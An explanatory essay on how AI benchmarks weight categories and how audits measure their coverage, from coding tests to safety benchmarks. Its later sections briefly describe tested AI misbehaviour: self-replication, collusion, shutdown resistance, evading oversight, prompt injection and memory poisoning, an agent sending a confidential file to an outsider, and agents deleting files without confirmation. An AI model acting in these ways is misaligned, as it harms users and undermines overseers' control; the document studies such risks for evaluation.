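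A common objection to Rudner is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide whether to accept the hypothesis. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and philosophers still dispute whether this reply works. AI evaluators could similarly publish a grade for each category and let readers choose the weights, although the evaluators would still have chosen the categories. Readers who are told only that B scored 75.4 cannot remove the 70% weight on coding, whereas they could apply their own threshold to a reported probability.

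### What the test claims to measure

Measurement specialists study part of this problem as construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. One component of construct validity is content validity, which requires the tasks to represent all important aspects of what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

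Sometimes a gap in a test's content is a factual mistake, which people can see without consulting their values. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict its performance with larger numbers.

"Safety" is harder, because people disagree about which aspects are important. Of the reviewed articles, 78.2% defined what they measured, and Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many disputes over how to measure such a concept are really disputes about what it should mean, and therefore about values. They want people to have these disputes openly, because mathematics makes them harder to follow for the people the system affects.

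### Weights from real usage

Perhaps an evaluator could avoid a judgment of value by matching the prompts to usage. If 60% of an airline's customers ask about bookings, bookings could make up 60% of its test prompts, and the weights would come from a fact about what customers ask.

It would also have decided to count every request equally. Suppose failure X happens once in 100 uses and costs the user 1 unit, while failure Y happens once in 100,000 uses and costs 10,000 units. The expected costs per use are

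$$X:\ \frac{1}{100}\times 1 = 0.01 \qquad\qquad Y:\ \frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 10{,}000 = 0.1$$

Suppose failure X occurs on 1 in 100 prompts and failure Y on 1 in 100,000, but Y does ten times as much harm in total. An evaluator who samples 1,000 prompts by frequency will see X about ten times and has only a 1% chance of seeing Y. If one model has only failure X and another has only failure Y, the second will almost certainly score higher, by about one percentage point.

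Adding prompts doesn't solve this. With 300,000 prompts, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing Y, but under pass-or-fail grading Y would still count for a thousandth as much as X. Grading by cost doesn't make the sample of 1,000 reliable either. For a model with both failures, the true cost is 0.11 per use, but the evaluator would estimate about 0.01 in 99 evaluations out of 100 and about 10 or more in the other one.

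An evaluator who knows where Y occurs can write prompts about that situation, as with users in crisis. Multiplying the failure rate on those prompts by how often the situation occurs and by how much harm a failure does then gives an estimate that averages 0.1.

All this depends on the figure of 10,000. Y is worse than X only if it does more than 1,000 times as much harm, and a usage log doesn't show how the two harms compare. Multiplying harm by probability is also a choice, since someone especially averse to disasters would give Y even more weight.

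In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiplied the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse each type of harmful request by how often that type appears in WildChat. The results were about 1.1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 6.9 for hate or toxicity, so by frequency hate counts about six times as much. Anyone who thinks a harmful answer about self-harm is more than six times as bad as one about hate would rank self-harm first.

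Even with good usage data, the right calculation depends on who will use the result. Yu and colleagues also tested chatbots on scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because its assumed platform share was 59%, against 3% for claude-sonnet-5. The burden estimates are rough, but a health official would want them, while a parent choosing a chatbot for one child would want the failure rate.

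### Tests with a narrow purpose

The builder of a coding test can reply that the test claims to measure only coding. This is a good defence, and some of the strongest critics of general benchmarks agree with it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues deny that any dataset can be neutral or universal, and recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope and context.

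The defence works only if claims about the score stay narrow. SuperGLUE averages scores on eight English-language tasks, but in 2021 Microsoft described its model's better-than-human score on the test as a milestone "toward general AI". Smaller overstatements are also common. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for testing school mathematics, but want more explanation when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning.

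Even a test with a narrow purpose requires a choice about how much each kind of task should count. A coding test needs some mix of new programs, repairs and security checks, and a bank and a games studio could reasonably want different mixes.

### A general ability factor

A stronger objection is that weights hardly matter because models that are good at one thing are good at everything. Suppose each model has a single level of ability *g*, and its grade in category *k* is *a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*g*, with *b*ₖ above zero. The aggregate score is then

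$$S = \sum_k w_k a_k + g\sum_k w_k b_k$$

The first sum is the same for every model and the second is positive, so models rank in order of *g* whatever the weights.

Real scores come fairly close to this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts that share at 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models. Rankings can also stay the same when the test items change. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an experiment in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition test, from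 new pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order didn't change.

Much of this pattern arises because newer models are better at most things. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor, and adjusting for it cut that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. A trend across years is little help to a buyer comparing two models from the same month. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a missing benchmark score better than one factor did with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

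These collections of tests also measure capability. Safety results are less uniform, since refusing harmful requests correlated negatively with answering harmless ones. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add a conceptual reply, which they first make about IQ. A general factor describes what a set of mental tests has in common, but people can't work out from statistics which narrower abilities are worth testing or why the results matter.

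The objection therefore works well for general capability across generations of models, but it doesn't show that weights are irrelevant when two current models are close or when the score is supposed to cover safety.

### Cost and habit

Weights may also not reflect anyone's values. The builders of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. According to Raji and colleagues, they then filtered these mainly by practical criteria, such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily accessible datasets and another 27.0% took some. Such choices then persist out of habit. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe a feedback loop in which popular benchmarks attract investment to the kinds of model that do well on them, which leaves other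 kinds further behind.

Builders probably often choose prompts without thinking about values, so a prompt set doesn't always record its builder's values. But Rudner left the question of what scientists think to psychology and sociology, and argued that the scientific method itself requires value decisions. People who make these decisions "unconsciously, haphazardly" leave part of the method out of control. A city that puts ambulance stations wherever it already owns land may have no opinion about which districts deserve faster help. Residents still wait for different lengths of time, and if they complain, the city has to defend a value judgment, perhaps a sound one, that the money it saved was worth the delay.

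### Four bases for weights

An evaluator can defend a set of weights by appealing to how often people do something, how much harm a failure causes, equality between categories or groups, or economic value. Each basis gives equal weight to a different unit, such as each use or each dollar, and the choice of basis can change which model comes out best.

Of the company's two assistants, A scores 80% on coding, 60% on writing and 99% on crises, and B scores 82%, 60% and 50%. Suppose that out of a million conversations, 600,000 are about coding, 399,000 are about writing and 1,000 involve a crisis. Suppose also that a bad answer in a crisis does 2,000 times as much harm as any other bad answer, and that customers would pay $5 for a good coding answer, $2 for a good writing answer and nothing for help in a crisis.

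| Basis | What it treats as equal | Coding | Writing | Crises | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Each conversation | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | B by 1.2 points |
| Severity of harm | Each unit of expected harm | 20.0% | 13.3% | 66.7% | A by 32.3 |
| Equality between categories | Each category | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | A by 15.7 |
| Economic value | Each dollar | 79.0% | 21.0% | 0% | B by 1.6 |

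Frequency is a sensible basis for choosing prompts when failures are about equally serious and the current users are the people the product should serve. But it gives no weight to people who stay away because the product doesn't work in their language.

Weighting failures by severity suits tests where some failures are much worse than others. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. Choosing a scale is difficult. In their test on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues used experts' judgments to convert four clinical levels of urgency into severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Ten cases at the second level therefore count as much as one at the top. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguished levels of severity,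 and 14 of those gave a principled basis for the levels.

Equal weighting is attractive when the categories are groups of people with equal claims, such as speakers of different languages. With other categories, redrawing a boundary can change the result. If the company split crises into suicidal thoughts and domestic violence, their combined weight would rise from a third to a half. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) mentions work on "clone-robust" weights, which aim to stop near-copies of a test from gaining influence this way. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a test of how well people can govern robots and other physical AI systems, calls equal weighting a "neutral default". It gives each of four families of metrics a weight of 25%, divided equally among the metrics in that family. But 18 metrics can't be split evenly among four families, so some metrics must count for more than others.

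Economic value provides a common unit, and benchmarks such as GDPval are already designed to represent paid professional work. But prices reflect who has money and who can enforce a claim. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American healthcare programmes that used patients' past costs to predict who most needed extra care. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, and made up only 18% of the patients one such model selected. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright failures might cost a medium-sized chatbot company roughly $10,000 a year. They multiply by the share of infringements that lead to legal action, about 0.2%, so infringements that nobody pursues add nothing to the estimate.

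Economic theory can refine a set of weights once someone has supplied values. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) derives the best weights for a benchmark whose scores influence what developers work on:

$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw$$

Here *w* lists how much each item contributes to people's welfare, *M* reflects how readily developers can improve it, Σ is the noise in the measurements, and *r* sets how much that noise counts. Without noise, the formula returns *w*, which has to come from outside it.

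Replacing the average with another rule doesn't avoid the choice. An evaluator could rank models by their worst category, but then improvements in other categories count for nothing. Voting rules have limits too. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates in an election can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and *Metritocracy* (2025) notes that researchers have proved a version of the theorem for benchmarks.

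### When a choice counts as disclosed

Every rule involves a choice, so much of the criticism concerns choices that evaluators don't state. *Position* (2026), a paper on how far to trust evaluation scores, accepts averages only if evaluators declare them: "the silent arithmetic mean is the abuse". Rudner similarly thought objectivity lay partly in "becoming precise about what value judgments are being and might have been made".

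Disclosing the weights doesn't change how good they are, but people can't object to weights they don't know about. A useful test of disclosure is whether a reader could work out how the ranking would change under their own weights. For that, the reader needs the grades in each category as well as the weights. EmbodiedGovBench passes in this respect because its design reports each dimension's score beside the total.

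The choice of prompts can be visible to some readers but not others. Anyone can download MMLU and count its questions, so a researcher can work out how much each subject contributes to the overall score. A buyer who sees only that score in a product announcement can't work this out. People affected by the results, such as users in crisis, may never see the score.

A complete list of weights can still leave out the most important choice, because a category with no prompts doesn't appear on it. The builders of HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a broad test from 2022, tried to deal with this. According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, the builders chose tasks for their social significance, acknowledged that the selection was contestable and incomplete, and listed gaps for later versions to fill.

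## Audits of capability benchmarks

HELM's builders listed the benchmark's gaps themselves. For benchmarks without such a list, other researchers can look for gaps with a coverage audit, in which they sort the items into categories and compare the result with what the benchmark ought to cover. They have audited tests of knowledge, coding and office work this way.

### How an audit works

The auditor first chooses the categories. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) argues that coverage has to be measured with respect to something, and a list of categories meets that need. An airline that sorts its test prompts into bookings, changes and refunds can discover that it has few refund prompts, but not that every prompt is in English. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) sorts benchmark items by whether they follow American conventions or other forms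 that users might expect. If an auditor finds 30 American forms and 10 others, the American share is 75%. A benchmark that covers its subjects evenly could still have an American share of 100%.

The auditor then labels every item. People can label a few hundred items by hand, but for hundreds of thousands, auditors use a language model, giving it each item and the list of categories. Some items belong in more than one category, so the auditor needs a rule for counting them. For example, a passenger who wants to cancel one flight and book another is asking for both a refund and a booking.

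Auditors who use a model to sort test prompts into categories also have to check its labels, usually by having people label a sample and comparing the results. Random mistakes tend to make the categories look more equal in size than they are. Consistent mistakes can be worse. If the model labels half the refund requests as change requests, the auditor will report a shortage of refund requests that doesn't exist.

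Next, the auditor needs a reference distribution, which is the share of items each category should have. It stands in for the target distribution and can come from usage logs, employment statistics or the builder's own description of the test.

A common measure of the gap is the total variation distance. If category *k* has a share *p*ₖ of the benchmark and *q*ₖ of the reference, the distance is

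$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Suppose the airline's customers make requests in a different mix from its test prompts:

| | Bookings | Changes | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Customers' requests | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The differences are 20, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40, and half of that gives a distance of 0.20. To match its customers' mix, the airline would have to replace 20 of its 100 prompts with prompts from other categories. The sum is halved because each replacement changes two categories, the one that loses a prompt and the one that gains it. The distance ranges from 0, when the two mixes are identical, to 1, when they have no category in common.

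The distance also limits how much the mismatch can distort a score. If a model's score in each category stays the same, changing from one mix to the other moves the average by at most the distance times the gap between the model's highest and lowest category scores. The mix therefore makes no difference for a model that does equally well in every category. The airline's assistant scored 0.95 on bookings and 0.40 on refunds, so the limit is 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11. Its average actually changed by 0.09, from 0.85 to 0.76.

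Total variation distance is a poor guide to rare situations. If one conversation in a thousand involves a crisis, a test set that omits crises but otherwise matches real use is only 0.001 away from real use. Auditors therefore also list the categories with no test items. *AgentAtlas* (2026) rates 15 benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, on six aspects of agents' work. A benchmark gets 2 for an aspect it scores directly, 1 if its tasks may require the aspect but it doesn't score the aspect separately, and 0 if the aspect is absent. Nine of the 15 get a 2 for using tools, one for memory, and none for efficiency.

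An auditor can also start from a particular use and search for items that test it. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool for such searches. One of its trial queries is about estimating calorie intake from descriptions of meals, a task that has its own benchmark. Other queries describe uses that existing benchmarks barely cover or leave out. If a good search finds nothing relevant, the auditor has found a gap in coverage without having to label a whole benchmark.

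### What 54 benchmarks contain

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. The researchers trained a small language model to label each item by subject, by the skill it requires and by whether it concerns a particular culture. The six broad subjects, which include science and culture, are divided into 64 narrower ones.

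On 307 items that already had suitable labels, the model was right about the subject 87.1% of the time, the skill 96.7% and cultural focus 98.6%. The subject test was lenient, because the model could give several subjects and needed only one to match. In a harder check, a person looked for wrong and missing labels on items that the model had given two or more subjects. On a scale where 1 means no errors of either kind, the model scored 0.835 for broad subjects and 0.754 for narrow ones.

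The researchers judged each benchmark against its own description. One of them read its abstract and documentation and listed every subject it was meant to cover, checking the full paper and sample items when those were unclear. A second researcher repeated this and agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks. By this standard, 65.1% of the English items fall outside their benchmark's stated subjects. NQ-open, a set of general questions, includes questions about Indian currency and Chinese spice powder. ToolBench, a test of using software tools, includes tasks that require knowledge of old basketball rosters.

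The 65.1% figure shows that a benchmark's name and description are a poor guide to its mix of subjects. A buyer who wants to test knowledge of sport might find suitable questions in a benchmark whose name and description don't mention it. The items counted in that figure aren't necessarily mistakes, because a test of tool use needs some subject, and basketball rosters may serve as well as any other.

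Every item also counts equally toward the percentage, so large benchmarks dominate it. ToolBench has 77,120 items and BBQ, a test of social bias, has 58,492. Together they make up more than half of the English items in the paper's list of datasets. HumanEval, a well-known coding test, has only 164. The typical benchmark could therefore match its description much more closely than 65.1% suggests. Labelling errors probably matter less. When the researchers corrupted up to 30% of the labels to imitate the model's usual mistakes, the figure rose only to about 69%.

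The researchers also compared three prompt sets that people use to summarise general ability: MMLU, Chatbot Arena and MixEval, which combines questions from existing benchmarks to resemble what real users ask. The humanities and social sciences account for 25.5% of the Chatbot Arena prompts but more than half of both MMLU and MixEval. This difference alone puts Chatbot Arena at a distance of more than 0.24 from both other sets. Questions about values or opinions make up less than 0.3% of MixEval.

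Versions of a benchmark in different languages can differ in their mix of subjects. Science and technology make up 76.1% of KMMLU, the Korean counterpart of MMLU, whereas the English original leans towards the humanities and social sciences. If a model scores worse on KMMLU than on MMLU, it may be weaker in Korean, weaker in science and technology, or both.

Labelling items from many benchmarks together can also reveal repeats. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports 285 pairs of nearly identical English questions across different benchmarks, most of them matching word for word. About 100 pairs link GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, to ToolQA, a test of answering questions with tools. Averaging scores from those two benchmarks counts the shared problems twice. Researchers can also use the labels to build new test sets with a chosen mix of items. The paper found that this changed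 some model rankings.

### Agent benchmarks and American jobs

An auditor can also compare benchmarks with the work people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 occupations in the United States. The study sorted tasks by domain, using 23 job families such as management, and by skill, using 41 activities such as getting information. These categories come from O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. The reference figures for employment and median pay come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

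The researchers used GPT-5, a language model, to read tasks and choose the matching domains and skills. To save money, they labelled only 10,288 of the tasks. For most large benchmarks, they drew tasks five at a time and stopped when new batches added almost no new categories. On a sample of 90 tasks, agreement between GPT-5 and two human annotators was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills.

Most of the agent tasks belong to computing and mathematics, and they mainly involve programming. By the paper's count, this domain accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Other domains get very little attention even though much of their work takes place on computers:

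| Domain | Share of benchmark examples | Share of the domain's work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
| Law | 0.3% | 70% |

The gap is more striking when the domains are measured by pay. Wang and colleagues multiplied each occupation's median salary by its number of workers, and found that management and law account for a disproportionate share of the total. Low-paid work in personal care also gets little attention, so benchmark builders don't seem to choose domains by pay alone. The researchers suggest that builders favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results, which fits the earlier point that ease of grading shapes most sources of prompts.

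The benchmark tasks also cover skills unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how much the skill matters in it. Few tasks involve interacting with other people, although most jobs do.

A benchmark with more tasks doesn't necessarily cover more domains. WebShop, an online shopping test, has 12,251 tasks but covers only 8.7% of the domains, while GDPval has 220 tasks written by human specialists and covers 47.8%. All 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domains, 85.4% of the skills, and apparently 13 of the 23 job families.

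The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, reports that 92.4% of employment lies outside programming. This figure overstates the gap in benchmark coverage because it includes manufacturing and other physical work that a software agent can't do. The shortage of management and legal tasks is better evidence, since people do most of that work on computers.

The audit's sampling and scope also affect the shares. Wang and colleagues labelled 300 of the 16,833 tasks in WorkArena, a test of office software, and all 198 in SWE-Lancer, a coding test. The percentages therefore do not describe the full pool of tasks or how often developers run each benchmark. The audit also covers only benchmarks in which a model acts over several steps. The researchers note that ordinary question-and-answer tests cover many of the neglected domains well, so a developer may already have evidence about a model's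 legal knowledge without knowing whether it can manage a case.

Some tasks have no obviously correct label. Building a music recommendation system could count as media work, because of its purpose, or as computing, because it requires programming. If annotators consistently chose the purpose, programming's share would fall. A buyer may also learn something about other jobs from programming tasks, because an agent can write software to do part of an accountant's or a manager's work. But Wang and colleagues doubt that general coding tests measure what is specific to those fields.

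### SWE-bench and real coding requests

SWE-bench, one of the best-known coding tests, covers a narrow range of programming tasks. Each task gives an agent a software project and a report of a problem, and the agent must change the code so that a set of tests passes. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) compared 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench with 14,603 real requests to coding agents.

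The researchers sampled 20,000 sessions from June and July 2026, about the same number from each day, and kept those that involved code. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, labelled the sessions using a scheme of 171 categories that describes each request in six ways, including the type of task, the technical field and the user's role. The researchers then applied the same scheme to the SWE-bench tasks.

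Debugging makes up 62.2% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14.2% of the real requests. When the researchers sorted by type of task instead, fixing bugs made up 67.4% of SWE-bench and 13.8% of the requests that had a task type. Web development was one of the areas with too few SWE-bench tasks. The total variation distance depends heavily on how the researchers sorted the requests:

| Categories | Number of categories | Distance between SWE-bench and real requests |
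|---|---|---|
| Broad technical field | 10 | 0.23 |
| User's role | 17 | 0.25 |
| Narrow technical field | 51 | 0.53 |
| Usage scenario | 46 | 0.57 |
| Broad task type | 10 | 0.72 |
| Narrow task type | 37 | 0.79 |

Splitting a category can raise the distance but never lower it. When debugging and web development are counted together as software engineering, an excess of one partly cancels a shortage of the other. Once they are separate categories, both differences count. A distance of 0.23 or 0.53 therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how fine the categories are.

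Missing labels also increase the measured distance. About 48% of the real coding requests have no task type, because they combined several aims or didn't fit the list. Among requests with a task type, 53.1% are programming tasks, compared with all SWE-bench tasks, which gives a distance of 0.47. The published distance is 0.72 because the calculation treats "no task type" as a category, and no SWE-bench task belongs to it. Requests the model couldn't classify therefore account for about a third of the published distance.

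The requests also come only from users of one service, which Shi and colleagues don't name, who agreed to let researchers use their data. The category names are translated from Chinese, and the usage scenarios include takeaway meals and group buying. Programmers at an American bank might ask for a different mix of work. The researchers say that scores based on this traffic describe one setting, not the preferences of users everywhere. Even so, the gap in debugging is so large that moderate differences between services probably wouldn't close it.

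### Choosing what to compare with

Every audit depends on its reference distribution, and auditors can reasonably disagree about which to use. Suppose 70% of a benchmark's tasks involve programming. Its distance from US employment, where the figure is 7.6%, is at least 0.62. Its distance from the work done at a software company, where the figure is 65%, could be as low as 0.05, and that company may be right to ignore the distance from US employment.

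Shi and colleagues also departed somewhat from real usage when they built a new benchmark from the requests. They started with 300 that closely matched the overall mix, then removed trivial edits, simple lookups and other requests that were unlikely to separate good agents from bad ones. They tried to keep the mix similar and ended up with 129. A benchmark that predicts everyday satisfaction may therefore need different prompts from one that ranks strong models.

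A buyer also can't tell from an audit of contents whether a skewed mix has put the wrong model first. That requires each model's grades by category. The limit from the airline example applies to leads as well as scores. Suppose one agent's lead over another varies by no more than five points across the narrow technical fields. With a distance of 0.53, switching from SWE-bench's mix to that of the real requests would change the overall lead by at most 2.7 points. That could reverse a one-point lead but not a ten-point lead.

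A mix of test prompts may suit one purpose but not another. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can resolve reported problems in existing software, many of which are bugs. A team with a long backlog of bug reports could sensibly prefer it to a random sample of everyday requests. The same score would be much weaker evidence for a company choosing an agent to build web pages.

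## Audits of safety benchmarks

Auditors can compare coding tests with real coding requests, but usage logs don't show how many test items a risk such as self-replication deserves. Safety auditors therefore usually start from a list of risks and count the items that address each one. Counting identifies risks with no items, but it can't determine how many items a risk needs, which depends on how bad the failure would be and, by the rule of three, on how rare it is.

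### Benchmark questions and the EU's list of risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Its Code of Practice lists capabilities (what a model can do, such as find security flaws) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as invent facts) that matter for these risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code.

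To choose the benchmarks, the researchers read public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They left out tests of coding and mathematics and chose six others: MMLU, BBQ (bias), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions). The developers' documents didn't mention Humanity's Last Exam, but the researchers included it to see whether a newer test matched the Code better.

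Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, giving a question several labels where necessary. The researchers tried three language models on the same questions and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels were closest to the experts'. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Gemini then labelled the whole collection. The table gives the three largest categories and every category with fewer than 100 questions.

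| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | More than 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Unreliable performance | About 36,000 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Power-seeking or harmful resistance | 15 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
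| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The large counts exaggerate how thoroughly these benchmarks test the top three categories. Most of the hallucination labels, 88,648, belong to MMLU questions, because the audit counts a wrong answer to any factual question as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, which is designed to provoke false statements, contributes only 738. Developers also normally score models on only MMLU's 14,042 test questions, whereas the audit's MMLU total of 115,700 matches the full download, which includes training and practice questions.

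At least one set of labels looks wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is implausible for an academic exam. The hallucination label appears on exactly the same number of questions.

The small counts are also uncertain. A sample of 597 questions probably contained none about autonomy, so the kappa figures are weak evidence of how well Gemini recognises such questions. But even if it missed nine out of ten, the true number of autonomy questions would be only about 50.

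The choice of benchmarks explains much of the pattern. A model taking an exam can answer questions about self-replication but has no chance to copy itself. The researchers' table of benchmarks in developers' documents also shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The audit left these out, so its count of 17 understates what developers publish about biological threats.

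### Tests that question counts miss

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers also use specialised and often confidential evaluations, including some by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo, so the zeros don't mean that nobody tests for these risks. The researchers conclude only that scores on public benchmarks are not enough on their own to show that a developer has assessed the risks in the Code. The private tests don't weaken that conclusion. A regulator may be able to ask for the results, but other readers can't tell which situations the tests contain or how the model did.

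Several risks with a count of zero also have public tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes RepliBench, a 2025 test with 86 tasks that measure whether an agent could replicate itself. The tasks include copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and setting up computing power to run them. ColludeBench and Colosseum test whether agents secretly cooperate against the interests of others. In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that test AI research ability.

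Counting questions would undervalue these tests even if an auditor included them. Adding RepliBench to the 194,955 questions would raise self-replication's share from zero to only 0.04%, though each RepliBench task can require many actions from an agent and an MMLU question requires one letter. A 2026 study of whether models resist being shut down ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and a count of distinct questions would leave out nearly all of those trials.

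### Known and unknown failures

An auditor can also ask how much people knew about a risk when they built a test for it. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in January 2026 and sorted them by whether people were aware of the risk and whether they had evidence about how it occurs.

| State of knowledge about the risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| People expect it and have verified it | Fixed prompts known to get round a model's refusals | 170 |
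| People expect it but don't fully understand it | New attacks found by automated search | 33 |
| Researchers have documented it, but safety tests overlook it | Worse performance on unfamiliar kinds of data | 5 |
| Nobody foresaw it | Herd behaviour among several agents | 2 |

About 81% of the benchmarks therefore test for failures that people had already expected and verified. This is partly unavoidable, since a builder can write a fixed prompt only for a failure that somebody has thought of. Tests for known failures are also useful, because models still fail them. But it is dangerous to treat a good result as evidence about failures the builder never considered.

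Builders could reduce that danger by listing what their benchmarks leave out, but they do so for only 72 of the 210. Most (143) test only a single exchange with the model, so they can't detect harm that develops over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative because they labelled the benchmarks by hand. The counts also weight every benchmark equally, regardless of how many major developers use it.

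Some newer tests cover longer interactions. AgentLAB, from February 2026, has 644 cases in which an attacker tries to manipulate an agent over many steps, for example by gradually shifting its objective. Li and colleagues report that such attacks succeeded about 70% of the time against GPT-5.1.

### How a high count can hide narrow tests

In May 2026, Li and colleagues published a coverage matrix of 40 agent-safety benchmarks, including AgentLAB. It shows which of ten risks each benchmark addresses, and whether the risk is its main target or a side issue. Nine benchmarks mainly target risks from several agents interacting, seven target risks to an agent's memory, six target privacy, and six target loss of human control. Five mainly target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None mainly targets robustness, which is whether an agent stays safe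 when someone rewords a request or an early error carries over into later steps.

Seven of the 40 benchmarks cover memory, and all seven concentrate on attacks, such as planting false information in the documents an agent consults. An agent's memory can also fail without an attacker. When a long task fills the space available for the conversation, the agent replaces earlier messages with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent may start deleting files without asking. Li and colleagues mention real incidents of this kind, but none of the 40 benchmarks tests for this failure. Another benchmark about planted information would increase the number of memory benchmarks without testing for it either.

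All nine multi-agent benchmarks give agents a fixed set of tools in an isolated test environment, and none tests whether one agent's mistake spreads through a group. Across the whole collection, 34 benchmarks use simplified environments of this sort, and only five run agents with real tools in containers or on live systems. Twenty-four benchmarks measure safety but not whether the agent does its job, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score.

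The matrix depends heavily on one person's judgment. The first author made the initial assignments, and three language models then reviewed them and suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries. Li and colleagues warn that this agreement probably overstates the reliability of the labels, because the models saw the existing answers. Their search ended in March 2026, so later benchmarks are missing. All six benchmarks in the autonomy row date from 2025 or 2026, so that row would have looked very different two years earlier.

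### SafeAudit

Category counts also can't show how many different ways of failing a benchmark covers within one category. In March 2026, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, introduced SafeAudit, a procedure that looks for unsafe behaviour a benchmark has missed. It deals with one environment at a time, such as email, and works as follows:

1. A language model reads descriptions of the agent's tools and lists 25 patterns of tool use in which something could go wrong.
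2. The model turns each pattern into 20 realistic requests, making 500 test cases.
3. A language model reads the existing benchmark's cases for that environment and writes a rule to prevent each failure, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
4. An algorithm selects a small group of rules that together prevent the benchmark's failures, and people remove repeats. Between 7 and 20 rules remain.
5. The researchers add these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition, they rerun the new test cases that are still unsafe and drop any that a judge model now considers safe.

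The share of the 500 cases that remain unsafe at the end is the uncovered rate.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to forward a company's quarterly financial results to "the billing head". A search returns two matches, one inside the company and one an outside contractor, and the agent sends the file to the contractor because that name comes first. The case counts as covered if the rules derived from the benchmark include one about asking the user when a search returns several people, because the agent should then stop and ask. If the rules concern only suspicious links and passwords, the agent still sends the file to the contractor and the case counts as uncovered.

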